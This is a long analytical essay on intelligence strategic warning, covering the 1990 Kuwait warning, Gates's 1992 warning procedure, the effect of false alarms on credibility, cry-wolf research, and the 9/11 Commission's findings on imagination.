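| 30–31 July | The Middle East officer writes that Saddam is not bluffing and could also conquer Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province | Some military action is likely if Kuwait stands firm |

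On 25 July, the NIO for Warning put the odds of military action at better than even, while the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) called it unlikely. An official who read both and hoped for the best could find support in a respectable document. The DIA's separate four-level alert system reached its highest level on 1 August, when the agency reported that an invasion was imminent, one day before Iraqi troops crossed the border.

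Most of the administration believed that Saddam was bluffing. Haass (2015), then the leading Middle East specialist on the National Security Council staff, recalls that he and most of his colleagues saw the build-up as gunboat diplomacy, meant to frighten Kuwait into producing less oil. Allen told Mitzel that he could not persuade Bush's national security team to rely less on what Arab leaders were telling them. Egypt's President Mubarak and Jordan's King Hussein were still offering reassurance on 31 July.

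These leaders knew Saddam, so it was reasonable to give their views some weight, but they were not independent sources. The American ambassador to Baghdad, April Glaspie, met Saddam on 25 July, the day of Allen's memorandum. She later told senators that he had promised "in very clear terms" not to invade and had telephoned Mubarak during the meeting to tell him the same (Los Angeles Times, *Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*). When Washington then heard from both its ambassador and Mubarak that there would be no invasion, both reports were based partly on Saddam's own assurances.

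An Iraqi invasion of Kuwait also did not seem to make sense in 1990. James Baker, the Secretary of State, wrote in his memoirs that no realistic calculation of Saddam's interests could have foreseen it. Governments in the region held that Arab states do not attack one another. Britain had taken the threat seriously in 1961 and sent troops to Kuwait before Iraq could invade, but few people in 1990 seem to have given that episode much weight. The United States also had a reason to hesitate before reacting, because most of its allies, Baker recalled, privately worried that spring and summer that it would overreact.

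The best argument against Allen's warning was that Iraq's troop movements could equally have been a bluff. According to an account of the crisis drawn from *The Commanders*, Bob Woodward's book about the Bush Pentagon, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney agreed that everything Saddam had to do to prepare an invasion was also what he would do to scare the Kuwaitis. If that is right, the movements were about as likely before a bluff as before an invasion, a likelihood ratio close to 1, and so were almost no evidence either way. An official who initially thought an attack 10 per cent likely would have needed evidence 13.5 times as likely before an attack as before a bluff to reach Allen's 60 per cent.

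Allen answered that the force was larger than a limited operation required. This is good evidence against a small land grab but weaker evidence against a bluff, since more tanks make a bluff more frightening. The supplies were stronger evidence against a bluff. DIA analysts saw a logistics site going up near the border on 23 July and the Republican Guard's supply train moving south on 27 July, and a government that is only bluffing has less need of either. Cheney's point was fair about the tanks in mid-July, but it was much weaker by the end of the month.

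Mitzel seems to go too far in thinking that Saddam's speeches alone should have made an invasion look nearly certain by 17 July. The troop reports that day were unconfirmed, and Saddam had also threatened in April to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq. Allen said the speeches were not a defining element of his analysis.

Allen's reputation may have mattered too, although there is no evidence that it did. Colleagues knew him as a brilliant man with offbeat views who picked fights with his superiors, so another dissent from him would not have been surprising. He had also, according to SourceWatch, wrongly dismissed reports of Egyptian and Syrian exercises near Israel in 1973, telling President Nixon in the daily brief that they were a bluff.

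The alarm eventually moved up the chain of command. In Woodward's account, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, stopped believing that Saddam was bluffing shortly before the invasion. He urged Cheney to alert the White House so that Bush could send Saddam a private warning. By then, a warning had almost no time to work.

### Gates's procedure of July 1992

In May 1992 Robert Gates, by then the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), conceded to a House committee that the agencies had badly misread Iraq. That month he also received the report of the DCI Task Force on warning. He had asked its members whether the warning system still made sense now that the Soviet threat had given way to instability in many places, and they answered that there was hardly a system at all.

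The members had a mixed view of the NIO for Warning. Officials at the National Security Council and the Pentagon, and congressional staff, repeatedly praised the NIO's work as insightful and generally ahead of emerging threats. But the members considered the creation of the post "a token approach", because successive DCIs had never given it definite operational responsibilities and enough support. Other agencies could treat the NIO's existence as a substitute for doing the work themselves. No earlier bureaucratic solution had lasted, so the members doubted that reorganisation alone would achieve much. They wanted trained analysts in a dedicated warning office in each major agency, and they wanted the NIO promoted to vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body to which all the NIOs belonged.

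Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, agreed to the warning offices but declined to promote the NIO. He wrote that he would give the NIO the necessary authority and could change the rank later if that proved insufficient. His memorandum of 17 July said the new procedure had to avoid two dangers: a significant number of false alarms, and warnings that people in the agencies or the policy departments "simply brushed aside". The procedure worked as follows.

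1. The NIO for Warning, or any agency's warning office acting through him, writes a warning report. It goes straight to the DCI and the heads of the agencies, within perhaps one or two hours of completion. This was to keep an alarm from waiting in a queue or sinking into a daily digest.
2. Each agency sends the NIO a written reaction by a deadline that he sets according to the urgency. Colleagues can no longer dispose of a warning by ignoring it. They also answer separately, so nobody has to negotiate the kind of common sentence that had weakened the Watch Committee's reports.
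3. At the same time, the staff responsible for collection requirements reports on what the agencies are collecting about the threat. Otherwise a reader may take a lack of evidence as reassuring when nobody has been looking. The task force had found little coordinated collection on emerging threats outside old ones such as North Korea.
4. The NIO summarises the replies and forwards them to the DCI, who decides whether to send the warning to policymakers and whether to commission a national estimate on that single issue. Either decision brings an order to intensify collection. This gave one person the job of stopping false alarms, and made it clear who had stopped a true one.
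5. Every six months a vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council reviews the system's output and reports to the DCI and the agency heads. Until then nobody had regularly checked how the warnings turned out.

Gates did not explain each step in these terms, but the steps match defects his task force had described. In the Kuwait case, this procedure would have required the DIA to answer Allen's memorandum in writing. The DCI would have seen "better than 60 per cent" and "unlikely" side by side, and someone would have had to look into the difference. The DIA's Middle East officer might have had a chance to shape the reply.

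The main weakness in Gates's steps is that they required the agencies to respond to a warning but not the President's advisers, who had found the 1990 warning unconvincing. The steps also don't mention the NIO's right under the 1979 directive to go directly to the President when time was short. They require a decision by the DCI before a warning report goes to the White House, which is a sensible guard against false alarms unless the DCI is the one who needs convincing.

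### What makes leaders act

Erik Dahl holds that prevention requires receptive leaders as well as specific warning, and Proctor judges that the Norwegian casebook generally supports him on this too. Allen's warning was fairly specific. It identified the country at risk, the size of the force and how much territory that force could occupy. But leaders were not receptive, so Dahl's research suggests that no procedure inside the agencies would have been enough.

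They appeared within days. By 5 August Iraqi forces were building up on the Saudi border, and Bush asked William Webster, then DCI, when they would be ready to invade Saudi Arabia. A speaker at a Brookings panel (2015) recalled the answer as "Now, Mr. President", and said it led to the decisions to send American forces to the Gulf. Webster's evidence was much like Allen's. Troops were massing near a border, and only Saddam knew why. Bush's advisers could no longer dismiss an attack as unthinkable, because Iraq had just invaded Kuwait. Iraq did not invade Saudi Arabia that summer, so the warning was never confirmed. It is still hard to say whether the American deployment prevented an attack or Saddam never planned one.

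Dahl's finding is awkward for a strategic warning unit because its warnings are early and therefore general, and it cannot make leaders receptive. The casebook argues, however, that the purpose of strategic warning is to prepare a government to act later. This happened in the Bergen case, where general warnings had already led to the law that officials needed when the Russian buyer appeared. Without that law, officials could not have acted on even an accurate tactical warning.

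The Kuwait case supports both Dahl and this reply. In August 1989 DIA analysts circulated a scenario in which Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Central Command, the American military headquarters for the region, adopted it for an exercise. The exercise tested a new plan for defending the Arabian Peninsula and, by coincidence, ran from 20 to 28 July 1990, while Iraqi divisions were assembling. It did not save Kuwait, but Central Command's commander could give Bush military options on the day of the invasion, and four days later the Saudi king agreed to admit American troops. The analysts who wrote the scenario had not needed to convince anyone that Iraq would attack Kuwait, which their own agency still called unlikely in November 1989.

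## What unconfirmed alarms do to credibility

Unlike the analysts who wrote the Kuwait scenario, a warning unit usually has to persuade someone, and it may have to do so after years of alarms that weren't followed by an attack. Even a very good unit would have such a record, because the events it watches for are so rare, but the record still looks damning.

### An illustration with invented numbers

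Suppose a country suffers one surprise attack in 20 years, or 240 months. Its warning unit has a 90 per cent chance of raising the alarm in the month of the attack and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in any other month. On average, the 20 years look like this.

| | Month with an attack | Months without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of months | 1 | 239 | 240 |
| Alarms | 0.9 | 11.95 | 12.85 |
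| Months of silence | 0.1 | 227.05 | 227.15 |

The unit raises about 13 alarms, of which 12 are false. About 7 per cent of alarms are right (0.9 ÷ 12.85). Most are false because the unit has 239 chances to raise a false alarm and only one to raise a correct one.

An alarm like this can still be worth acting on. The chance of an attack after the alarm is 7 per cent, about 17 times the 0.4 per cent chance in an average month. A precaution is therefore worth taking if it costs less than 7 per cent of the loss it would prevent, because that is what doing nothing would cost on average. A leader who could prevent $10 billion of damage should be willing to spend up to $700 million, even though the attack probably won't come.

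L covers only the damage that the precaution would prevent, and C should include side effects, such as frightening the adversary into attacking first. Measures with a low C pass the test most easily. Jack Davis (2003) compares the government to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still install outdoor lights and better locks. A 7 per cent alarm might justify moving ammunition forward when it would not justify full mobilisation.

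### How far trust should fall

Now suppose the leader gives even odds that the unit has this much skill rather than guessing at random, and that it would raise the same number of alarms either way. Twelve alarms then pass without an attack. A skilled unit's alarms go unconfirmed 93 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent for a guesser's, since a random month has a 1 in 240 chance of an attack. Each unconfirmed alarm therefore multiplies the odds that the unit is skilled by 0.93 ÷ 0.996, or about 0.934. Twelve of them reduce the odds from 1 to 0.44, a probability of about 31 per cent. The leader should trust the unit less, but this is far from proof that the unit is useless, and one confirmed alarm would raise the probability to 88 per cent.

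The 31 per cent figure depends on the leader looking only at the alarms, treating them as independent, and assuming that no response averted an attack. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Change in the assumptions | Trust after 12 unconfirmed alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| The alarms came from three crises, four in each, and count as three | 45% |
| The response to an alarm averts half of all attacks | 40% |
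| The leader also counts the 228 months when the unit was silent and nothing happened | 51% |
| The leader expected a skilled unit's alarms to be right half the time | 0.03% |

Counting the months without an alarm is fairer. If no attack came during the period, the leader can check only the false-alarm rate, and 12 false alarms in 240 months is what a skilled unit should produce. Few leaders are likely to count this way, because the unit sends them nothing in the months without an alarm.

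The unit's credibility depends most on what leaders expect an alarm to mean. A leader who took each alarm to mean a 50 percent chance of attack would, after repeated unconfirmed alarms, become almost certain that the unit was worthless, even though it had performed just as its designers intended.

A miss also damages credibility far more than a false alarm. If an attack came with no alarm, even odds would fall to about 10 per cent. A unit that wants to survive therefore has a reason to warn too much, and some officials suspected that this was happening. Davis mentions a senior policymaker who was indignant at what he saw as a bureaucratic imperative to warn "to meet weekly deadlines and quotas".

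### The warning paradox

A warning can look false because leaders heeded it and prevented the event. If a government moves troops to the border and the adversary sees them and calls off the attack, the alarm goes unconfirmed and the unit's record looks worse. If responses always worked, a skilled unit's alarms would never come true, and nobody could tell them from guesses by checking what happened next.

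A unit can also excuse any mistaken alarm by claiming that the response to it averted the event. One check is to look at alarms that nobody acted on, since no response could have averted those events. Another is to wait for evidence from the other side, which may take decades to emerge and is not always truthful.

Israel's experience in 1973 shows how hard it is to tell whether an alarm was false. That April and May, reports reached Israel that Egypt was preparing to attack across the Suez Canal. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, judged war unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was less sure, and the army went on an alert that lasted until August. No attack came. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wrote in his memoirs that he had never meant to attack in May and had staged the preparations to deceive Israel, which would make this a false alarm. His version deserves some suspicion,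 because he had an interest in appearing to have planned it all. Other accounts say he had real plans and postponed them, partly because Syria was not ready. The Israeli alert may have contributed to the delay.

In early October the signs returned, stronger than before. Egypt massed troops at the canal under cover of an exercise, Syria reinforced its front, and the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries. Zeira's directorate still called war unlikely. Israel started a general reserve call-up only on the morning of 6 October, after a late warning from a spy, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

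Whether the spring alert caused the October failure is still in dispute. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that Moshe Dayan, the Israeli defence minister, explained afterwards that the earlier scares had cost Israel $10 million each time and that he had not taken the next one seriously. If true, this would be a clear case of crying wolf, but the account is second-hand and comes from Sadat, who claimed to have tricked Dayan.

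There are good reasons to doubt that this explanation is complete. Military intelligence had not raised the spring alarm, so it had not been embarrassed by a false one. Its analysts relied on what Israelis came to call the conception, a belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, put much of the blame on this belief, which was older than the spring alert. Elazar, whose caution had looked mistaken in the spring, still pressed for full mobilisation on the morning of 6 October.

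The spring alert probably did most of its damage by raising Zeira's credibility. He had been right when the chief of staff was worried, so people trusted his next reassurance more than they should have. In the invented example, a month in which the unit correctly gives no warning raises trust in it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because someone guessing would have been right almost as often.

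If being ready would have saved Israel at least $1 billion in a real war, then by the cost rule the $10 million spring alert was worth ordering at any probability of war above 1 per cent.

### Do people stop listening?

Psychologists call the decline in response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in a long series of experiments, collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In the basic design, he led participants to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then announced a similar threat, which they reacted to with less fear. Later participants could also protect themselves. They received three successive warnings before the shock, which gave them three minutes to act, and most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz treated fear and protective action as separate outcomes. The distinction is useful here because a minister can be less afraid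 after repeated alarms and still order precautions.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested decisions more directly. Students managed a simulated road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made financial sense once the chance of freezing reached 20 per cent. A computer aid advised some players to salt below that threshold and others only above it, which changed how often its advice proved false. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the results for 354 students.

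| The aid advised salting when the chance of frost reached | Share of this advice that proved false | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score above 1 means players made the advised choice more often than people who received no advice. Trust rose as false alarms fell, but compliance dropped again at the 40 per cent setting, perhaps because the aid was missing freezing nights. The effects are modest, but the false-alarm rates cover a narrow range and are all well below the invented warning unit's 93 per cent.

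Research on tornado warnings comes closer to real life. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74 per cent of American tornado warnings over a recent five-year period were false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 onwards in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, went with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Trainor and colleagues, summarising this research, give a higher range of 29 to 40 per cent for casualties. Casualties are an indirect measure, since Simmons and Sutter could not see who took shelter.

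Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. If the ratio enters their model in percentage points, as seems likely, a ten-point rise corresponds to about 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action. Yet the people they interviewed had little idea of the ratio. About 65 per cent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although most areas had a ratio above 50 per cent. A ratio that people do not perceive seems unlikely to affect their behaviour directly, so something else about those counties may be responsible. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the finding.

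A later survey in the south-eastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted protective action, and residents who believed that false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Older studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect either, and LeClerc cites evidence that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again. The research on drivers is mixed too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which people complied with collision warnings at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms.

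UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at triggering action over time. That claim is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, though the effect does occur in some places. Carnation, a small town in Washington state, had repeated false sirens. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else had come.

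None of this research tests a head of government who hears a dozen alarms in 20 years. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family a few minutes, whereas mobilising an army may cost millions and start a war, so a leader has more reason than a family to become reluctant to act. The evidence on officials is mainly testimony. Davis writes that they remember warnings that proved to be false or "aborted positives", and that this memory and the cost of unnecessary defences can lead them to delay or reject action.

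Strategic warning is also at a disadvantage because it comes early. Black and Ashley (2011) cite findings that tornado warnings reduced casualties with up to about 15 minutes' notice, while longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning. One possible explanation is that people decide the alarm was false when no tornado appears. If so, a strategic warning given six months ahead may well seem mistaken too. Proctor finds the same worry among writers on intelligence, who say that warning too early can be as harmful as warning too late. He also quotes John Bird, a former NIO for Warning, as saying that late warning "is not warning, it is entertainment".

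### Betts on the price of sensitivity

After a surprise, governments usually want a more sensitive warning system. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that such a system is less likely to miss an attack but raises more false alarms. These make the people who receive them less responsive, which cancels part of the gain. Betts concluded that reforms could improve intelligence only at the margins and that some failures were inevitable.

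The invented unit shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose its chief can set the threshold for an alarm higher or lower.

| Threshold | Attacks detected | Monthly false-alarm rate | Alarms in 20 years | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 3 | 20% |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 13 | 7% |
| Sensitive | 99% | 15% | 37 | 3% |

If leaders heeded every alarm, the sensitive setting would protect the country best. But if 36 false alarms led them to ignore half of all alarms, they would act before only about 50 per cent of attacks, fewer than under the strict setting if they heeded every alarm.

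Cost matters even if leaders never tire of unconfirmed alarms. If each response costs 5 per cent of the loss from an attack, acting on the original unit's alarms is still better than ignoring them. But the strict unit would cost less overall, because the original unit's ten extra responses cost more than its extra detection saves. The original setting is best only when a response costs between about 0.4 and 3 per cent of the loss, and the sensitive setting is best below that range. Lower response costs therefore justify a more sensitive unit.

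Betts's argument is sound but incomplete. The tornado studies suggest that fatigue is weaker and less regular than he feared, and the trade-off between misses and false alarms applies only at a given level of skill. Better evidence, such as the supply movements near Kuwait in 1990, can reduce both at once.

### What might protect a unit's standing

The best-supported remedy is to state a probability. In LeClerc's experiment, players who received advice at the correct 20 per cent threshold did better when they also saw the chance of frost. Their average expected cost per night fell from about $1,050 to $991, and their compliance score rose from 1.11 to 1.20. Reducing false alarms by raising the threshold to 30 per cent, without stating a probability, made no significant difference.

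Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a larger effect. Their 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. In the version most like a warning unit's situation, protection was expensive and the sensible default was to do nothing. When the forecast made protection worth buying, players who saw the probability of a loss bought it 88 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for those who saw only a recommendation. Past false alarms made both groups less likely to respond, but the effect was stronger when the advice came without a probability. In a second study, the experimenters explained how they calculated the recommendation, but this did little to make up for the missing probability.

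In LeClerc's earlier experiments, players who saw a probability of around 20 per cent salted less often than players who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was still the right choice. A leader who reads "7 per cent" may likewise fail to take a justified precaution. For rare events, LeClerc suggests stating how much the odds have risen compared with normal. In the invented example they are 18 times higher than usual, which sounds much more urgent, but he warns that such figures have made people overcautious in medicine. A sensible warning would give the probability, the increase over normal, and the cost of the precaution being considered.

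A unit that states probabilities can also have its forecasts scored. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were very good at telling events that would occur from events that would not, and senior analysts did this better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence: they gave probabilities closer to 50 percent than their accuracy justified. A leader can judge a unit's credibility better from a record like this than from the memory of a few alarms.

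Scoring forecasts would help a warning unit less than it helps forecasters who make more predictions, because the unit has so few alarms to score. A common method averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event and 0 for none, so lower scores are better. If 7 per cent of a unit's alarms are right and it gives each a 7 per cent probability, it will score about 0.065. If it gives the same alarms 90 per cent, it will score about 0.75, so exaggeration shows up quickly. But a colleague who always says "zero" will score 0.07, and 13 alarms are far too few to separate that from 0.065. The unit would do better to forecast smaller steps as well, such as whether reservists will go home by the end of the month, because these come true or fail often enough to build a record.

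Graded alerts are another way to avoid promising that an event will happen. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* recommends presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings. It cites the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean, which later reviewers judged justified although the feared eruption never came. Experience with terrorism alerts is less encouraging. The United States used a five-colour national scale from 2002 to 2011, but the level never fell to either of the two lowest colours, and people learn little from a scale that hardly moves. De Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, in *Underestimating terrorism threat*, argue on theoretical grounds that terrorism alerts can even lead the public to underestimate the danger.

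Somebody therefore has to say when an alarm is over. On 19 February 1975, the day after the agencies agreed to replace the Watch Committee, a visiting general asked the planners of the Strategic Warning Staff whether it would issue a follow-up when it was time to lower the alarm "flag". CIA's *Strategic Warning Staff* (1975) records general agreement that it should, even if the reassuring intelligence was already available to everyone. Forty years later, Trainor and colleagues found no official or informal mechanism for telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

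A correction will not completely undo an alarm. In January 2018 the authorities in Hawaii mistakenly announced an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send the all-clear. UCI News reports that some people's anxiety stayed high for at least two days, and that some did not know whether to believe the corrections. Explaining the cause of a false alarm may help. LeClerc cites research on car warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause.

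The greater danger is lowering the alarm too soon, as Helms nearly did ten days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In a useful notice, analysts would state whether they now think the alarm was mistaken, whether the adversary has withdrawn, perhaps because of the response, or whether the forces are still in place and only the tension has dropped. In August 1968 they would have had to report that the Soviet army was still ready to move.

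## The 9/11 Commission's call to institutionalize imagination

Between April and 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, received at least 52 warnings about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network. None was specific enough to trigger particular precautions, according to JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security [9/11 Commission]* (2005). On 11 September, al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners and flew two of them into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. Nearly 3,000 people died.

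In *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the eleventh chapter of its July 2004 report, the bipartisan 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The commission wrote that this would take more than an expert who could picture aircraft as weapons. Terrorists had already used trucks and a boat for suicide attacks, so aircraft were not a great leap. The routine the commission described is largely the indicator method that Grabo and Patton had used against the Soviet army.

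### Aircraft as weapons, step by step

The Commission reduced the method to four steps: think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify indicators of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible, and adopt defences that would deflect the attack or at least give earlier warning. It then asked what the CIA's Counterterrorist Center (CTC) had done about aircraft at each step.

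The CTC had never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, although suicide attacks had become a principal tactic of Middle Eastern groups. The Commission believed that anyone who did this analysis would soon have noticed the plotters' main difficulty, finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die in it. No group had yet found such a person.

Once analysts know what the plotters lack, they can watch for signs that the plotters may be acquiring it, such as a suspected terrorist taking lessons on large jets or trying to buy an advanced flight simulator. The CTC had no such indicators, so it never asked other agencies to look out for flight training. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. George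 Tenet, then the DCI, received a briefing on the arrest headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect on warning, because nobody had worked out beforehand what such news might mean.

Nobody had studied the defences either. The FAA received the many threat reports that mentioned aircraft, but it reacted only to specific and credible threats. The Commission thought a serious study of suicide hijacking could have led to hardened cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights, and crews who expected something other than a hostage-taking.

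The commission's members already knew how the attacks had been carried out when they chose flight training as an indicator, and they opened the chapter by quoting Wohlstetter on hindsight. Most foreigners at American flight schools simply wanted to become pilots, so training alone would have been weak evidence of a plot. But suspected extremists at flight schools must have been rare, and an analyst in 1999 who was thinking about large jets could plausibly have thought to look for them by considering who could fly the planes.

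The gap extended beyond aircraft. *The Performance of the Intelligence Community*, an earlier 9/11 Commission staff statement, reported no evident analysis of boat bombs before al-Qaeda used one against the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000, although the Office of Naval Intelligence had people who understood such attacks. Analysts had applied the methods mainly to al-Qaeda's pursuit of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Otherwise, the Commission concluded, the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried."

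The Commission's finding that warning methods were not really tried against al-Qaeda is fair, but it doesn't show that they would have worked. Analysts had used them before the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the invasion still surprised President Johnson.

### How terrorism warning lost its watcher

The NIO for Warning had yielded responsibility for terrorism to the CTC, and an interagency board then issued periodic threat advisories. The CTC's staff knew the most about terrorists, which presumably made it seem a sensible choice, but the center was part of the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies, and its analysts mostly supported operations. Tenet's deputy conceded that the CTC's 30 to 40 analysts worked mostly on collection.

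The staff statement gives an example of how this affected longer work. By 1998 one CTC analyst had written a comprehensive paper on bin Laden's organisation. Her supervisor considered it unpublishable and divided the subject into four papers for four other analysts. Two of these took more than two years to appear, and the other two were unfinished on 11 September.

Tenet recognised the weakness in late 2000. In July 2001 the CTC set up a branch for strategic assessments. Officials regarded the decision to add about ten analysts as a major bureaucratic victory, but the CTC struggled to find them. The branch's new chief reported for duty on 10 September 2001.

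Other parts of the system might have compensated. Gates's 1992 measures were meant to strengthen warning in every major agency, but the Commission heard that they had languished under his successors. National estimates could have prompted a debate about how serious the threat was. The 1995 estimate was good. It predicted attacks inside the United States and listed Wall Street, the White House, the Capitol and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. By the time of the 1997 update, the agencies had learned that bin Laden ran his own terrorist organisation, but the update mentioned him in only three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. The agencies produced no further estimate on terrorism before the 9/11 attacks.

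The Commission had already heard a similar account from Mary McCarthy, a CIA officer who was NIO for Warning before she joined the White House staff in 1996. In her written testimony of 14 October, *Statement of Mary O. McCarthy* (2003), she said Gates's system "atrophied" when he left. She thought the greatest obstacle to warning was current intelligence, the daily reporting that senior officials ask for. Managers assign their best people to it, and those people have no time to research or test a second explanation. Analysts who did explore unlikely disasters worked in separate units, and other managers urged their bosses to leave the problem to "the people who know about" it.

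McCarthy described her own method in seven steps, which are more demanding than the Commission's four.

1. Set out a range of outcomes, from devastating to benign.
2. Reason backwards from each one to what the adversary would have to do. One of her examples was terrorists who wanted to use aeroplanes as weapons.
3. Rank these actions by how essential they are to the outcome.
4. Sort the evidence under each outcome, and keep every hypothesis alive until something disproves it.
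5. Look for the gaps this exposes, and press the collectors to fill them.
6. Add new hypotheses as the evidence suggests them.
7. Issue a series of warnings, each more precise about how likely and how close the event is.

The fourth step would have mattered most in 2001. Analysts who expected attacks abroad demanded stronger evidence for an attack at home, and a list of the hypotheses still under consideration makes that double standard easier to see. McCarthy also set a stricter test than Grabo, who considered a warning complete once the policymaker knew he had received it. McCarthy considered it complete only when the policymaker had decided how to respond, even if he chose to do nothing for now.

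She told the Commission that having an NIO for Warning was "not sufficient", because one person could not run warning analysis across all the agencies and might never seem to have the authority. She had held the post herself, which gives her view some weight. She wanted people in every analytic unit to be accountable for warning. For terrorism, which she considered a special case, she also asked at the hearing for a separate group of analysts with access to foreign and domestic information and no part in collection or operations (9/11 Commission, 2003).

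### Was imagination really what failed?

When the report came out, the Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, said that the attack was above all a failure of imagination. The report also calls imagination the "most important failure", in a passage quoted in PBS News Hour's *Final 9/11 Report Cites Need for One Intelligence Chief* (2004). In Slate's *Show Me the Money*, published the day the report came out, the journalist Fred Kaplan blamed incentives instead and wrongly claimed that the report said nothing of the sort about imagination. But he was right that several people had imagined something very close to the attack, as the Commission's own evidence shows.

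| Who imagined it | The scenario | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Clarke, White House counterterrorism chief, in a 1998 exercise | Terrorists load a business jet with explosives and fly it at Washington | Pentagon officials could scramble fighters but had no mechanism for getting rules of engagement from the president, and the exercise did not settle the problem |
| FAA intelligence analysts, August 1999 | A "suicide hijacking operation" by bin Laden's group | They judged it a last resort, because it would leave no chance to bargain for prisoners |
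| Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace | A hijacked airliner from overseas crashes into the Pentagon | They dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from an exercise about war in Korea |
| A Justice Department lawyer, apparently on his own initiative | The government has to shoot down an aircraft | He analysed the legal issues |

Kaplan's explanation is that nobody in power felt compelled to act. He points out that the FBI never received the money for a counterterrorism plan it drew up in 1998, and that the FAA had only 12 names from a watch list of thousands. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of Central Intelligence, told the October 2003 hearing that if he had asked before the attacks for five or six times the budget to meet the threat, everyone from his own comptroller to Congress would have called it an overreaction.

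Incentives probably explain more than a lack of ideas does. They help explain why nobody closed the gap in the air defences that Clarke's exercise exposed, and why the CTC had no analysts to spare for flight schools. The two diagnoses are compatible, though, because the Commission's routine was partly a way to make officials follow up ideas they would otherwise have dropped.

The Commission also used "imagination" to mean grasping how many people al-Qaeda might kill and how soon, a sense that Kaplan's list does not address. Its members did not believe that leaders had grasped this. Before the attacks, the network and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. A week beforehand, Clarke sent the national security adviser an angry note that asked her to picture the day after an attack, and even he wrote of "hundreds" of dead.

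This is also the best answer to Responsible Statecraft (2021), which called the intelligence work a strategic success because the agencies had identified the threat, and described their failure to identify the plot as tactical. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the Commission that they had understood bin Laden was a danger. But if strategic warning is supposed to make leaders reconsider whether the country is ready, it succeeded only in part.

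A harder objection is that officials can imagine far more attacks than they can prepare for. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of terrorist threat warnings. In congressional testimony published by Brookings as *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a witness said that good intelligence work also depends on judgement and on where a country puts its resources.

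Imagining more attacks also makes a warning unit less credible, because more sets of indicators produce more false alarms. Suppose a unit writes indicators for 100 possible attacks, and each set produces a false alarm in only 1 per cent of months, the rate of the strict unit in the earlier example. The unit will raise about one false alarm a month, or 240 in 20 years.

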